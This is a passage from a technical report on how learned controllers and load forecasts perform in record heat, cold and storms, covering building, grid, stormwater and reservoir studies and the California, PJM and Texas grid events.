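Every week the researchers moved a three-month window of training data forward seven days and retrained the networks and the controller. They compared this relearning controller with a fixed one over 31 weeks. The table shows average changes in energy use relative to the building's existing rule-based control.

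| | Relearning controller | Fixed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Heating energy | −7.2% | +54.9% |
| Cooling energy | −12.6% | −12.8% |
| Total saving per week | 88 kWh | 9 kWh |

The fixed controller had last trained in warm weather. When the weather turned cold, it kept supplying cool air, which the rooms' heating units then had to warm.

On 12 October, the temperature dropped and the air handler switched to a different heating coil. Both controllers failed to keep the building comfortable. The relearning controller recovered only after it had retrained on the week that included the change. The weather was ordinary for autumn but outside the range of the previous three months.

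Naug and colleagues state that relearning works when the system changes slowly enough for retraining to keep up. If conditions change by at most L per day and the controller retrains every Δt days, it is never more than L × Δt out of date. At the European warming rate given earlier, 0.047 °C a year, the average temperature rises by about 0.001 °C between weekly retrainings. But a cold front can lower the temperature by 15 °C in a day, and a three-day freeze can begin and end before the next retraining. Relearning therefore works well for slow drift and for lasting changes in the building, such as a stuck valve or a new pattern of use, but it helps little in sudden record weather.

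A three-month window also drops the previous winter before the next one arrives, the same weakness as ERCOT's ten-day window. Naug and colleagues limited this loss by starting each week from the previous week's networks instead of from scratch. But they also cleaned the data by removing values more than two standard deviations from the norm, which in a temperature record would be the hottest and coldest hours.

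Later studies added ways to detect change and trigger retraining, or transferred controllers to buildings in other climates. Jang and colleagues point out that this work addressed lasting changes, and that the resulting controllers would still do poorly in short spells of extreme weather that are rare in their training data.

Testing a controller in another climate at least shows how it performs in a different range of weather. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained building controllers for London, New York, Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, then tested each one's strategy in the other cities. Strategies learned in cities with more variable temperatures transferred better, as expected if a wider training range helps. But each controller was trained on a single year of weather, which has only a 5% chance of including a 1-in-20-year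 cold spell.

### Grid controllers and the loss of power lines

On power grids, researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning to deal with overloaded lines. The controller can switch lines off and on, change how they connect inside a substation, or adjust the output of power plants. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible arrangements, and a larger one can have more than 65,000. Much of this research uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Grid2Op was also the basis for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions.

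Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* that the winners of these competitions were fragile. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that disconnects power lines to lower the controller's score. It could attack once every 50 steps, or about every four hours of simulated time. They then retrained one of the winning controllers, from the Korean university KAIST, with the attacker present. The table gives the average time before a blackout on a grid with 36 substations, in runs of at most 72 hours.

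| Controller trained against | No attack | Random line loss | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 61.5 hours | 5.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Random line loss | 62.2 hours | 8.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Learned attacker | 72.0 hours | 25.7 hours | 27.8 hours |

Training against random failures helped only slightly, and not at all against the learned attacker. Training against the attacker helped in every test, including the one without attacks. Storm damage isn't targeted, but it tends to bring down several lines in the same area, so it may be worse than random failures, which is a reason to train on deliberately difficult cases.

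Performance in normal operation was a poor guide to robustness to attack. On a scale from −100 to 100, the KAIST controller normally scored 47.9 and the Nanyang controller 2.7. Against an attacker that had trained on a third controller, KAIST's score fell to −23.1 and Nanyang's only to −6.8.

Competition entries were hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and actions. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to create *RL2Grid*, a standard benchmark on the same simulator. Its tests last a month, compared with a week or less in most earlier work. The team tried three standard algorithms for switching, each alone and with a simple rule that lets the learned controller act only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. At other times, the rule either does nothing or gradually restores the grid's normal layout. The table shows how much of the month the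 best algorithm kept the grid running in the easiest version of each task, which has 50 possible actions.

| Grid | Learned controller alone | With the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line loss | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random line loss and batteries | 7% | 28% |

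On the largest grid with random line loss, even the best controller survived only about eight days of the month. Controllers that adjusted power plants instead of switching lines survived at most 25% of the month on any grid. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours of computing, so more training might improve these figures. They also tested a version of one algorithm that penalises unsafe states, such as overloaded lines, but it did badly even on the smallest grid and still broke the limits often. These are standard algorithms that more specialised controllers build on, so the results are a baseline rather than the best that reinforcement learning can do.

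These grid experiments simulate the loss of equipment but not extreme weather. Marchesini and colleagues mention weather as a cause of unplanned outages, but the simulator represents it only by disconnecting a random line. Demand and generation follow synthetic data. In a real heat wave, demand rises while hot lines can carry less power and some plants lose output, and the experiments don't test controllers under that combination.

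RL2Grid also ends a run as soon as demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes separated from the rest. A controller trained this way never practises load shedding or reconnecting the separated parts, which operators have to do in the worst events. In *Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power Grids*, Zhao, Chen and Jin (2022) modified Grid2Op so that it could continue through a large blackout, and cited the 2021 Texas power crisis as a reason. They tested their controller on a 14-substation grid that started with several lines already disconnected, but did not simulate a freeze. The controller improved with training but did not find the best response to the test event.

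### Measuring performance over time

Most of these studies summarise a controller's performance as an average, which can hide a decline. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three hypothetical controllers that have the same average score. One is steady, one declines slowly, and the third starts highest and ends lowest. An operator would want the steady one.

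In one proposed method, the experimenter runs two copies of the same trained controller in the same simulation with the same random numbers, so that they behave identically until time T, when conditions change for one copy only. If X₁(t) is that copy's score at time t and X₀(t) is the other's, the total effect of the change up to time N is the sum of X₁(t) − X₀(t) from T to N. When the experimenter can't control when the change occurs, the recommended alternative is to fit a trend to the controller's scores and project it forward with a 99% prediction interval.

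The crash test would work well for weather. A researcher could run a building controller through the same summer twice, add a record heat wave to one run, and continue for some weeks afterwards to see how long the building takes to recover. The trend projection is less useful because it extrapolates from past performance and assumes the shift will continue as before, so it can miss a controller whose performance stays flat over 100 mild days but fails on the first extreme one.

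Fujimoto and colleagues altered the images that controllers received in Atari video games, and in a power-system simulation they replaced some of a group of five cooperating controllers. Replacing one or two with controllers trained in another group made little difference, but replacing three caused performance to drop sharply. A single untrained replacement reduced performance more than three trained ones. The result is relevant to a utility that replaces its controllers one at a time, but the researchers did not test either method on weather, so it provides no evidence about heat or cold.

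### Stormwater systems

When reinforcement learning is used to control a stormwater system, the state is the water levels and rainfall, the actions are settings for gates, valves and pumps, and the reward penalises flooding. In 2020 Abhiram Mullapudi and three co-authors published a method for doing this in real time with deep reinforcement learning, and similar work has followed.

*Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) describes a controller for the outflow of an existing pond in Denmark. Its developers combined reinforcement learning with formal methods, which can show that a strategy is safe in every situation the model allows. In three-day simulations, the controllers were safe and close to optimal. But such a guarantee covers only the rain that the model can produce, so it would not hold in a cloudburst beyond that range. The developers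 left validation on real data to future work.

*From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses large language models instead of reinforcement learning to control seven pumps in a simulated Chinese sewer network. One model reads official weather warnings, and a second combines them with written advice from experienced operators to decide which pumps to run. The language models can empty the storage tanks before rain begins, whereas the existing rules start a pump only when the water in a tank reaches a set level. If a proposed action fails a safety check, the existing rules take over.

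Over ten real storms from 2015 and 2016, the system reduced flooding and sewer overflows by 69–91% compared with the existing rules. Tian and colleagues also ran a conventional optimiser that repeatedly simulates the next 30 minutes and picks the best action. It reduced them by 79–95%, but only because it was given perfect knowledge of conditions throughout the network and unlimited computing time. Each decision took more than 1,000 seconds, while the pump settings had to be updated every 600 seconds.

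These results are encouraging for ordinary heavy rain, but the smallest improvement came in the storm that caused the most flooding under the existing rules:

| | Existing rules | Language models | Idealised optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding and overflow in the worst storm | 207,700 m³ | 64,200 m³ | 34,200 m³ |

Ten storms are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers chose them to be representative rather than record-breaking. The system is also limited by the warnings it receives. The red level starts at 100 mm of rain in three hours, so the colour alone does not distinguish a 100 mm storm from a 250 mm one. The system's advantage would probably shrink in a cloudburst that arrived without warning. Tian and colleagues also found that replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed how well the system performed.

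### Reservoir policies in a projected climate

Researchers such as Jonathan Herman, Julianne Quinn, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti have studied how to operate reservoirs as the climate changes over decades. In one common approach, an optimiser searches for a policy, a function that uses the water level, the date and sometimes a forecast to set each day's release. The optimiser runs each candidate through the historical flows and keeps those that best balance water supply, hydropower and flood protection. Researchers then run the chosen policy, unchanged, through flows based on climate projections.

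Such a policy can fail because a moderate change in the weather can require a much larger change in the policy. Suppose the worst three-day flood on record brought 500 million m³ of water, and the river below the dam can safely take 300 million m³ in that time. An optimiser given only this record would keep 200 million m³ of the reservoir empty in the flood season, since any more would waste storage. If the worst flood becomes 20% larger, the inflow rises to 600 million m³ and the dam needs 300 million m³ of empty space, 50% more than before.

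Optimising over many simulated floods instead of one record would add a safety margin but leave less water stored in most years. Either way, the test is only as reliable as the projected flows. Around the Great Lakes, Wi and Steinschneider's LSTM predicted a much larger fall in river flow under warming than the more realistic conventional models did. A policy that appears to run short of water under one model's projections might do well under another's.

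### Limits of the simulators

Air conditioners lose capacity as the outside air gets hotter. Building simulators usually represent this loss with curves fitted to equipment tests, so simulating a 50 °C afternoon can require extrapolating from measurements taken at lower temperatures. If the extrapolation overstates capacity, a controller trained in the simulator can learn to rely on cooling that the real machine would not deliver.

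The problem is more serious when the simulator is a learned model. Naug and colleagues trained their networks only on data from the building under its existing controls. They rewarded their controller for improving on those controls and discouraged it from departing far from them, because unfamiliar actions could make the networks extrapolate and predict savings that did not exist. They acknowledge that this may have ruled out better strategies. The restriction also meant that the experiment could not show whether an unusual action, such as heating the building far above its normal temperature before a freeze, would have worked.

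Most building models treat the outdoor temperature as given, so they leave out the warming caused by waste heat from air conditioners. Yu and colleagues cite projections in which models that ignore this feedback underestimate summer cooling energy by 40% and overestimate winter heating energy by 10%. They trained their controllers in a simplified model without the feedback, then evaluated them in an urban climate model that included it. The feedback is likely to matter most in a heat wave, when air conditioners are running throughout a city.

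Researchers often check a controller by moving it to a more detailed simulator. When Jang and colleagues switched from hourly to 15-minute calculations, the reward fell by 8.5% for the ordinary learned controller, 3.1% for ActivePLR and hardly at all for the fixed rules, although the rules still scored lower overall. Both versions of the simulator use the same equations for the same equipment, so the test can detect sensitivity to small numerical differences but not errors in the physics.

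Drainage models have similar gaps. Engineers calibrate them on measured storms, but a record storm can block a grate with debris, raise the river above the outfall or cut the power to the pumps. An engineer can add such failures by hand, reduce the capacity of pumps or air conditioners by 10% or 20%, and see at what point the controller can no longer compensate. This requires only a plausible range for the equipment's limits, not their true values.

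## Heat waves on the grid: California in 2020 and 2022, the eastern United States in 2026

No learned controller ran the grid during the heat waves in California in 2020 and 2022 or in PJM's region in 2026. Operators had load forecasts, optimisation software that turned forecasts and bids into schedules, and control-room staff who could override both. These events are therefore evidence about forecasts and how people use them, but not about how a learned controller would have acted. Even the evidence about forecasts is limited, because several things went wrong at once and the operators' emergency measures changed the demand they were trying to predict.

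### The California outages of August 2020

On the evening of 14 August 2020, the reserves of California's grid operator, CAISO, fell below the required minimum of about 6% of load. At 6:38 pm it declared its highest level of emergency and had utilities cut off customers in rotation for about an hour. The next day it did so again, for 20 minutes from 6:28 pm. The outages affected about 492,000 customers on the first evening, for 15 minutes to two and a half hours each, and 321,000 on the second, for up to an hour and a half.

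These figures come from the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) by the grid operator (CAISO), the state's utility regulator (CPUC) and its energy commission (CEC). They found three factors rather than a single root cause: planning that did not allow for such extreme heat, capacity targets that neglected the early evening, and day-ahead market practices that hid the shortage. Their final analysis confirmed all three, according to the CPUC (2021).

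Planning rules required each electricity retailer to contract for enough capacity to meet a peak demand that had an even chance of being exceeded, plus a 15% margin. Operating reserves took up 6 percentage points of that margin, leaving 9 for both plant failures and hotter weather. The energy commission estimated that the August 2020 heat was a 1-in-35-year event. Three days in July 2006 had been hotter than any that month, but no other heat wave since 1985 was comparable, so a load model trained on the previous ten summers would have had no similar event in its data.

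Heat alone does not explain the second outage, because CAISO ran short on 15 August even though the need for capacity was 0.7–1.7% below the planned margin. On 14 August, it had exceeded the margin by 1.3–2.5%. The planners had set their target for the hour of highest demand, assuming that a system with enough capacity at that hour would have enough at every other. This was reasonable when most plants could run around the clock. With a lot of solar power on the grid, supply is tightest later, when demand minus wind and solar output peaks. On 14 August, demand peaked at 46,802 MW at 4:56 pm. By 6:51 pm, wind and solar output had fallen by 5,431 MW, more than demand had fallen. On both days, CAISO declared the emergency within 15 minutes of the later peak in demand minus wind and solar output.

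### Forecasts, schedules and market software in 2020

It would be easy to blame the day-ahead problems on a bad load forecast, but most of them arose elsewhere. In CAISO's day-ahead market, retailers submit bids for the electricity they expect their customers to use. Together they bid for 3,386 MW less than the actual peak on 14 August and 3,434 MW less on 15 August, or about 7–8% of demand. CAISO makes its own separate forecast of total demand. The shortage then stayed hidden for three reasons:

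- The market software treated the retailers' bids as the demand to be met. Because the bids were too low, there appeared to be power to spare, and the software accepted sales to buyers outside California.
- Traders can make purely financial bids, called convergence bids, on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices. These normally help to bring the two prices together. On these days they added apparent supply with no power plant behind it.
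- CAISO runs a further check, called residual unit commitment, that compares physical supply with its own load forecast. An earlier software change, which was needed elsewhere in the market, stopped this check from exposing the gap.

Forecast error probably caused some of the retailers' shortfall. The consumer group UCAN argued in testimony to the state regulator that slow access to customers' recent smart-meter data worsened the short-term forecasts of retailers other than the big utilities. The rest of the shortfall may reflect how retailers chose to bid, but the totals do not separate the two causes.

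The software's rules worked when the market had enough supply, because low bids and some extra exports then did little harm, but they failed when supply was tight. CAISO suspended convergence bidding for several days from 18 August and corrected its reliability check from 5 September. Until that correction, the check did not test exports against CAISO's load forecast as it should have, so even a perfect forecast would not have been enough. Anyone who evaluates a learned forecaster on such an event needs to know whether the software downstream could use a correct forecast.

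### Why heat across the whole West mattered

The August 2020 heat wave was a spatially compounding event, in which extreme heat struck several connected regions at once. California normally imports power when demand is highest, but temperatures were 6–11 °C above normal across the western United States, and California's neighbours needed their power too. Imports were therefore lower than usual just as California's demand rose. Offers of imports still exceeded the amount under contract by 2,600–3,400 MW. Some of this power could not reach California because weather had put a major line in the Pacific Northwest out of service, which reduced transfer capacity by about 650 MW.

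The weather also reduced supply within the state. Gas plants lost 1,400–2,000 MW of capacity, largely because of the heat. Drought had left less water for hydropower, and high clouds from a storm reduced the sunlight reaching some solar farms. On 15 August, wind output fell by 1,200 MW in the hour to 6:12 pm, shortly before the second round of outages.

As with heat and drought, treating high demand and lost imports as independent understates the risk. Suppose demand exceeds the planned margin in one year out of 35 and imports fail in one year out of ten. If the two are independent, both happen in the same year only once in 350 years. If the heat that raises demand also stops the imports, both happen close to once in 35 years. Even an accurate learned load forecaster would not show this risk, because it predicts demand, not how much power neighbouring states can sell.

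CAISO expected much larger shortfalls from 17 to 19 August. The governor's office organised a statewide effort to cut demand and find more supply, and California avoided further rotating outages on those days. A useful forecast can look wrong afterwards because people change their behaviour in response to it.

### The record demand of September 2022

A ten-day heat wave in 2022 pushed CAISO's load to 52,061 MW on 6 September, about 11% above the peak on the day of the first outage in 2020. In *September Heatwave Analysis* (2022), Guillermo Bautista Alderete, CAISO's director of market analysis and forecasting, reported that several Californian cities broke records more than 100 years old. But the three-day average temperature across the CAISO region was a 1-in-25-year event, based on 28 years of data. The training data for a region-wide load model could therefore have included similar average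 heat, while a model for a single city might have been well outside its training range.

Even the record load is slightly uncertain. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers, noted in its *Preliminary Analysis of California's Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022) that CAISO's published data gave a peak of 51,426 MW for the same afternoon. The difference is 1.2%, about the average error of the best ERCOT load models described earlier.

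Operators knew from forecasts by 30 August that a record was likely, and the day-ahead forecast for 6 September made outages look almost certain. At 10:09 that morning, CAISO announced an emergency for 4 pm. It later raised the emergency level, which allowed it to call on backup generators and on customers paid to reduce their use. At 5:17 pm it raised the level to the highest and told utilities to prepare to cut off customers. During this last stage, its reserves never fell below 6.2% of load, just above the minimum.

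### How operators adjusted the forecasts by hand

CAISO's *Q3 2022 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2022), by its market monitoring department, found that operators had manually raised the models' load forecasts to "extraordinarily high levels" before the market software used them. In the day-ahead reliability check, the largest increase was 10,000 MW, for the hour from 5 to 6 pm on 9 September. In the 15-minute market, operators added 5,000 MW between 5 and 7 pm throughout the heat wave.

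The operators raised the load forecast to keep the software from accepting exports that California did not have the physical supply to support, so these numbers do not mean that the forecasting model was wrong by 10,000 MW. Suppose that available supply is 50,000 MW, forecast load is 48,000 MW and outside buyers want 4,000 MW at low priority. The software serves the load and sells the remaining 2,000 MW, which leaves nothing spare if a plant fails. If an operator adds 5,000 MW to the load forecast, the forecast exceeds the supply, so the software cuts all the low-priority exports. The added load does not exist, so 2,000 MW stays in reserve.

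This method worked partly because CAISO had changed its day-ahead check in September 2020 so that it could cut unsupported exports. Bautista Alderete put the resulting reduction in the day-ahead market at over 1,500 MW. The method worked less well in the real-time market, which used the wrong penalty prices to rank exports against other demand, and some low-priority exports still went through. Staff had to intervene again, and CAISO did not correct the software until 13 October.

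Operators were already routinely adjusting the forecast by hand, and had done so more and more since 2017. From July to September 2022, they raised it in 45% of the 15-minute intervals, by an average of 1,344 MW, or about 4% of load, and lowered it in fewer than 2%. In the evening hours when net demand climbs fastest, the average adjustment was about 2,200 MW, roughly 1,000 MW more than a year earlier.

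These habits can mislead anyone who uses the records to build or judge a learned model. An evaluator who treats the number that entered the market as the model's forecast will greatly overstate the model's error. A controller trained to copy the operators would learn to add several thousand megawatts on hot evenings without learning why. It would have kept adding them even after CAISO fixed the export rules that had prompted the additions.

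Manual adjustments also have side effects. Bautista Alderete attributed higher real-time prices to them, and high prices cause batteries to discharge. On 6 September, high prices caused CAISO's batteries to run down too early. Cal Advocates found unusually heavy discharging between 1:30 and 4:30 pm and suspected the dispatch software, which planned only about an hour ahead and so did not account for the evening peak. The batteries' highest output that evening was 2,839 MW, compared with 3,359 MW the day before. Manual adjustments may have contributed by raising prices further, though prices would have been high without them.

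Operators then dispatched batteries by hand from 6 to 8 September. A separate software fault also kept some batteries from charging early in the day. The dispatch software was an optimiser with no learned parts, but a learned controller with a short planning horizon could make the same mistake, discharging energy at 2 pm that is needed at 7 pm. The building controller described earlier, for example, gave little weight to rewards 12 hours away.

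### The text alert and its effect on the data

At 5:45 pm on 6 September, California's emergency services office sent an alert to mobile phones asking people to turn off or reduce non-essential power until 9 pm. CAISO first estimated that demand fell by about 2,000 MW over 20 to 30 minutes, while RTO Insider's *CAISO Reports on Summer Heat Wave Performance* gives 2,385 MW in 20 minutes. CAISO's later report put the savings from calls for conservation and other efforts that day at about 1,510 MW, according to Utility Dive. These estimates measure different things, and a fall in metered load includes the usual evening decline and the effect of any other measures, so the alert didn't cause all of it.

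The drop in demand makes the day's forecasts hard to score. If a text alert cuts demand by 2,000 MW, a forecast that correctly predicted what people would have used without the alert appears about 4% too high. A model retrained on these meter readings also learns that demand drops sharply on extremely hot evenings. Its forecast for the next such evening will then be too low, unless the state sends another alert and people respond as well as before. Voluntary savings are harder to correct for than load shedding because no one records how much each household switched off.

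CAISO never ordered load shedding during the heat wave. Municipal utilities cut off 46 MW of load on 6 September because a dispatcher at the Northern California Power Agency misread the new emergency level as an order to do so. Local failures also cut power to about 50,000 customers of the utility PG&E on 7 September. Most of the heat-related damage across the state was to overloaded transformers and substations, which an accurate forecast for the whole system does not protect.

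In *California ISO posts analysis of September heat wave* (2022), CAISO attributed the outcome to many improvements since 2020, including 3,500 MW of new batteries, state programmes that supplied extra power outside the market, better coordination and conservation by customers. Net imports were about 6,500 MW on the critical evening, plus another 1,000 MW through a real-time market shared with other western grids. Bautista Alderete also noted that the heat varied across the region, which helps explain why neighbouring grids could help in 2022 but not in 2020, although demand across the whole western grid also set a record on 6 September. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much better forecasts contributed. Demand peaked higher in 2022 than in 2020 but there were no ordered outages, which suggests that capacity and preparation mattered more than how extreme the day was.

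### PJM's record on 2 July 2026

PJM forecast electricity demand much more accurately for its 2026 summer record than for the winter storm of December 2022, when its forecast was off by about 8%. On 2 July, the average high temperature across its region, weighted by electricity use, reached an all-time record of 36 °C. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), the dispatch department's account, lists the load forecast among the day's successes.

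The size and even the direction of the forecast error depend on whether demand-response cuts are added back to the metered load. S&P Global reported a forecast peak of 166,241 MW for that day. Metered load peaked at 162,713 MW, but PJM had asked demand-response customers to cut their use by about 6,100 MW. With those cuts added back, PJM estimated the peak at 168,158 MW, above the record of 165,563 MW set in August 2006. Micek (2026) noted that the estimate was still subject to confirmation.

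| Measure of the 2 July peak | Load | Error of the 166,241 MW forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metered load | 162,713 MW | 2.2% too high |
| Load with demand response added back | 168,158 MW | 1.1% too low |

The second comparison is fairer if the forecast described what customers would use without any cuts. Either way, the error was small for an all-time record. This is encouraging evidence that a load forecast can stay accurate just beyond past experience. But the hottest earlier peak day in Dajewski's comparison, which goes back to 2012, had an average high only about half a degree lower. The heat had also built up over several days, which gave forecasters recent loads to work from. We can therefore infer little from this result about a heat wave that breaks the old record by several degrees.

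Forecasts made months ahead did worse. PJM had forecast a summer 2026 peak of about 156,400 MW, according to WDAD (2026), and the estimated peak was 7.5% higher. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of the region, pointed out that the peak was within 1,000 MW of 169,126 MW, a level that PJM gave only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. PJM's load had also exceeded its seasonal forecast the summer before, by about 6,000 MW. Two hot summers in a row are a reason to check the seasonal forecast for bias, though they don't prove it.

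### Holidays, saturation and smoke

Once the holiday weekend began, the day-ahead forecast was less accurate and overestimated loads. PJM attributed this to the holiday and to errors in the temperature forecast. Thunderstorms had cooled the region as the heat wave ended. In December 2022, extreme weather near a holiday had led to the opposite error, a forecast that was far too low, so a developer can't solve the problem with a fixed correction for extreme weather on holidays.

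PJM also lists "possible saturation" in its load models as a challenge. This probably refers to the point at which air conditioners are running continuously and cannot draw much more power however hot it gets. A model that extends a steep temperature-demand curve past that point will forecast too much demand, as it would for heaters in a severe freeze.

During a second heat wave in mid-July, smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada settled over the region from the 15th to the 17th and kept temperatures about 1–4 °C below the day-ahead forecast. Dajewski (2026), in *July Hot Weather Operations*, reported that the smoke reduced load and made both load and solar output harder to forecast. Temperature errors of this size matter a great deal in a heat wave because load can rise steeply with temperature. Between 30 June and 1 July, the region's average high rose by 2.8 °C and its peak load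 by 11,900 MW, or more than 4,000 MW per degree.

On the smoky days, the relation between temperature and demand may have been the same as usual, and the load model's error came largely from its temperature input. Smoke lowers demand for cooling but also cuts solar output, so it has opposing effects on the need for power plants.

PJM's monthly averages show none of this. The average hourly error was 1.63% in June (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*) and 1.60% in July (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). The average error at the daily peak fell from 2.09% to 1.77%. July was better by both measures, although it included the all-time record, most of the holiday weekend and the smoke.

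### Emergency powers over data centres

Even with a good forecast, PJM needed emergency measures. Power plants with a combined capacity of about 18,400 MW were out of service when demand peaked on 2 July. Demand minus wind and solar output was about 149,000 MW at that time and peaked later at about 153,500 MW, the same evening problem that California had in 2020.

Demand response depends on forecasts because customers need notice. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) lists when PJM called on each group of customers. On 2 July PJM notified the first customers at 11:30 am, but did not call on those with emergency backup generators until 5 pm. Some of them were entitled to two hours' notice, so they did not have to respond until 7 pm, an hour after metered load had peaked. The next day PJM called the same group at 2 pm. The example shows that a forecast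 helps only if someone acts on it early enough, though staff may have had good reasons to wait on the first day, since emergency measures are costly and restricted.

The US Department of Energy also issued emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that let power plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits, much as an order for CAISO had done in September 2022. During the first heat wave, 94 generating units exceeded their limits for a total of 1,107 hours. Unlike the 2022 order, the 2026 orders also covered backup generators at large loads, including data centres. For the mid-July heat wave, the Department covered both power plants and backup generators in a single order that lasted a week.

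When a data centre switches to its own generators, its load disappears from the grid while its computers keep running. For the grid, this works like demand response, but with whole facilities dropping off at a time. A load model cannot predict the switch from the weather. PJM could give the model a record of past orders to switch, but that record would contain very few examples, and the next order might have different terms.

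### Rising demand at the same temperature

Data centres also change load on days without any emergency. *PJM's Summer Search* (2026), by the consultancy Energy GPS, found that evening load at a given temperature had drifted upward from year to year, and attributed much of this to data-centre growth in the mid-Atlantic and the Ohio Valley. This upward drift is concept shift. Hotter days bring covariate shift, and PJM had both in the same week.

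Dajewski's comparison of past peak days lets readers look at similar weather in different years. All the days below were weekdays. The temperature is the average high across the region, and the index combines temperature with humidity.

| Day | Temperature | Index | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2013 | 33.9 °C | 83 | 157,500 MW |
| 25 July 2016 | 33.9 °C | 83 | 150,200 MW |
| 16 July 2024 | 33.9 °C | 83 | 152,600 MW |
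| 29 July 2025 | 32.8 °C | 83 | 153,700 MW |
| 23 June 2025 | 35.0 °C | 84 | 160,200 MW |
| 1 July 2026 | 35.0 °C | 84 | 161,600 MW |

Load at the same temperature fell by 7,300 MW between 2013 and 2016, possibly because of more efficient appliances and rooftop solar panels, and has risen since. A model trained on the years around 2016 would have forecast too little load for 2025. The rise between the last two days is uncertain because PJM had called on demand response in June 2025, which may account for part of the difference. Regional averages can also hide differences in where the heat was, and load is higher on the third hot day in a row than on the first. These few days are enough to show that the relation between temperature and load changes, but not to measure how fast.

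The two kinds of shift are hard to tell apart when they happen together. If the most recent days in an archive are also the hottest, data centres and heat rise together, and a model with temperature as an input but no measure of data-centre growth can attribute the added demand to heat. Suppose data centres add 2,000 MW of demand each year while the year's hottest day gets 0.5 °C hotter. A model fitted only to those hottest days would overestimate the effect of each degree by 4,000 MW, roughly doubling the true effect in PJM's early-July heat. It would fit the past well, but its forecast would be far too high in the next record heat wave if data-centre growth had stopped, and too low on a mild day after more data centres had opened.

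Fitting the model to ordinary days as well would reduce this error, because data centres run in mild weather too. It would be more direct to meter data centres separately, forecast their load from their computing schedules, and train the weather model only on the remaining load. The data centre forecast would still need to account for cooling equipment, which draws more power on hot days and can fail in extreme heat.

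## Winter storms on the grid: Texas in 2021 and the storms since

Load forecasts were fairly accurate in the heat waves but have been less reliable in winter storms. Demand was far above the forecasts in December 2022 and far below them in January 2026. People and scheduling software ran the grid in all of these storms, so the evidence again concerns forecasters and not learned controllers.

### The Texas blackouts of February 2021

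On 3 February 2021, ERCOT's meteorologist warned that the coldest weather of the year was coming to Texas. Micek reported that over the following days ERCOT's staff asked transmission companies to postpone repairs and updated load forecasts, including the likelihood that wind turbines would ice up. On the morning of Sunday 14 February, as the storm later known as Uri took hold, they asked the public to save power.

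Plants then failed faster than ERCOT could replace them. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) found that gas plant capacity out of service rose from 12,000 MW at noon on 14 February to 25,000 MW a day later. Coal plants lost another 3,000 MW and nuclear plants 1,300 MW. More wind turbines also stopped, but the power lost to wind outages, adjusted for wind speed, fell over those 24 hours.

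American grids run at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly for too long can damage a turbine, so relays disconnect the generator automatically. This reduces supply further and can bring down a whole grid within minutes. Soon after 1 am on 15 February, ERCOT ordered utilities to start cutting off customers. The frequency still dropped below 59.4 Hz and, by ERCOT's later account, stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have begun to disconnect generators across the state. Even so, King and colleagues attribute the loss of eight units, with a capacity of 1,800 MW, to frequency problems during the event.

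ERCOT's load-shedding orders reached about 20,000 MW. Energy Central gives 23,418 MW, which appears to include cuts on neighbouring grids. Outages that were supposed to rotate between neighbourhoods lasted for days in many places. About 4.5 million customers lost power, and estimates of the death toll range from just over 200 to about 700.

### The planning scenario, the daily forecast and the frozen plants

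People who blame the blackouts on bad forecasting often combine two claims, one about a planning document from the previous autumn and one about the forecasts ERCOT made during the week of the storm. A separate claim is that frozen equipment was the main cause.

ERCOT's planning document was certainly wrong. Before each winter, ERCOT published an assessment that compared available power plants with possible demand. Its extreme scenario for 2020–21 was a peak of about 67,000 MW, which assumed a repeat of the 2011 freeze's weather. King and colleagues estimated the error at about 9,600 MW, or 14%. The scenario was based on one past winter rather than a weather forecast, so its error can't be used to judge how well ERCOT's load models worked.

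The daily forecasts are much harder to judge. King and colleagues found that weather models could not predict the timing of the extreme cold to within one or two days, or how severe it would be, and those errors would have carried over into load forecasts made several days ahead. By the day before the blackouts, the danger was clear enough that ERCOT appealed to the public. Judging the forecast for 15 February requires knowing how much power customers would have used without the blackouts, and there are only estimates of that. ERCOT estimated 76,000 MW, and two climate scientists at Texas A&M University estimated 82,000 MW. A forecast of 75,000 MW would have been about 1% too low by the first estimate and 9% too low by the second.

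The evidence is strongest for frozen equipment. Weather-related problems disabled about 30,000 MW of capacity at their peak, and fuel shortages disabled another 6,700 MW at theirs. The grid lost almost half of its generating capacity. Gas plants accounted for 55% of the unplanned outages, according to Goggin's (2026) testimony to Congress. In a single day, 13,000 MW of gas capacity failed, which was more than the entire error in the planning scenario. A more realistic scenario might have persuaded plant owners to prepare better, but it would not have kept their equipment from freezing in the short term.

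The storm broke no low-temperature records in many parts of Texas, and several plants failed at temperatures above the minimum their owners had declared. A learned model that predicted plant output from those declared limits would have been wrong even with a perfect weather forecast.

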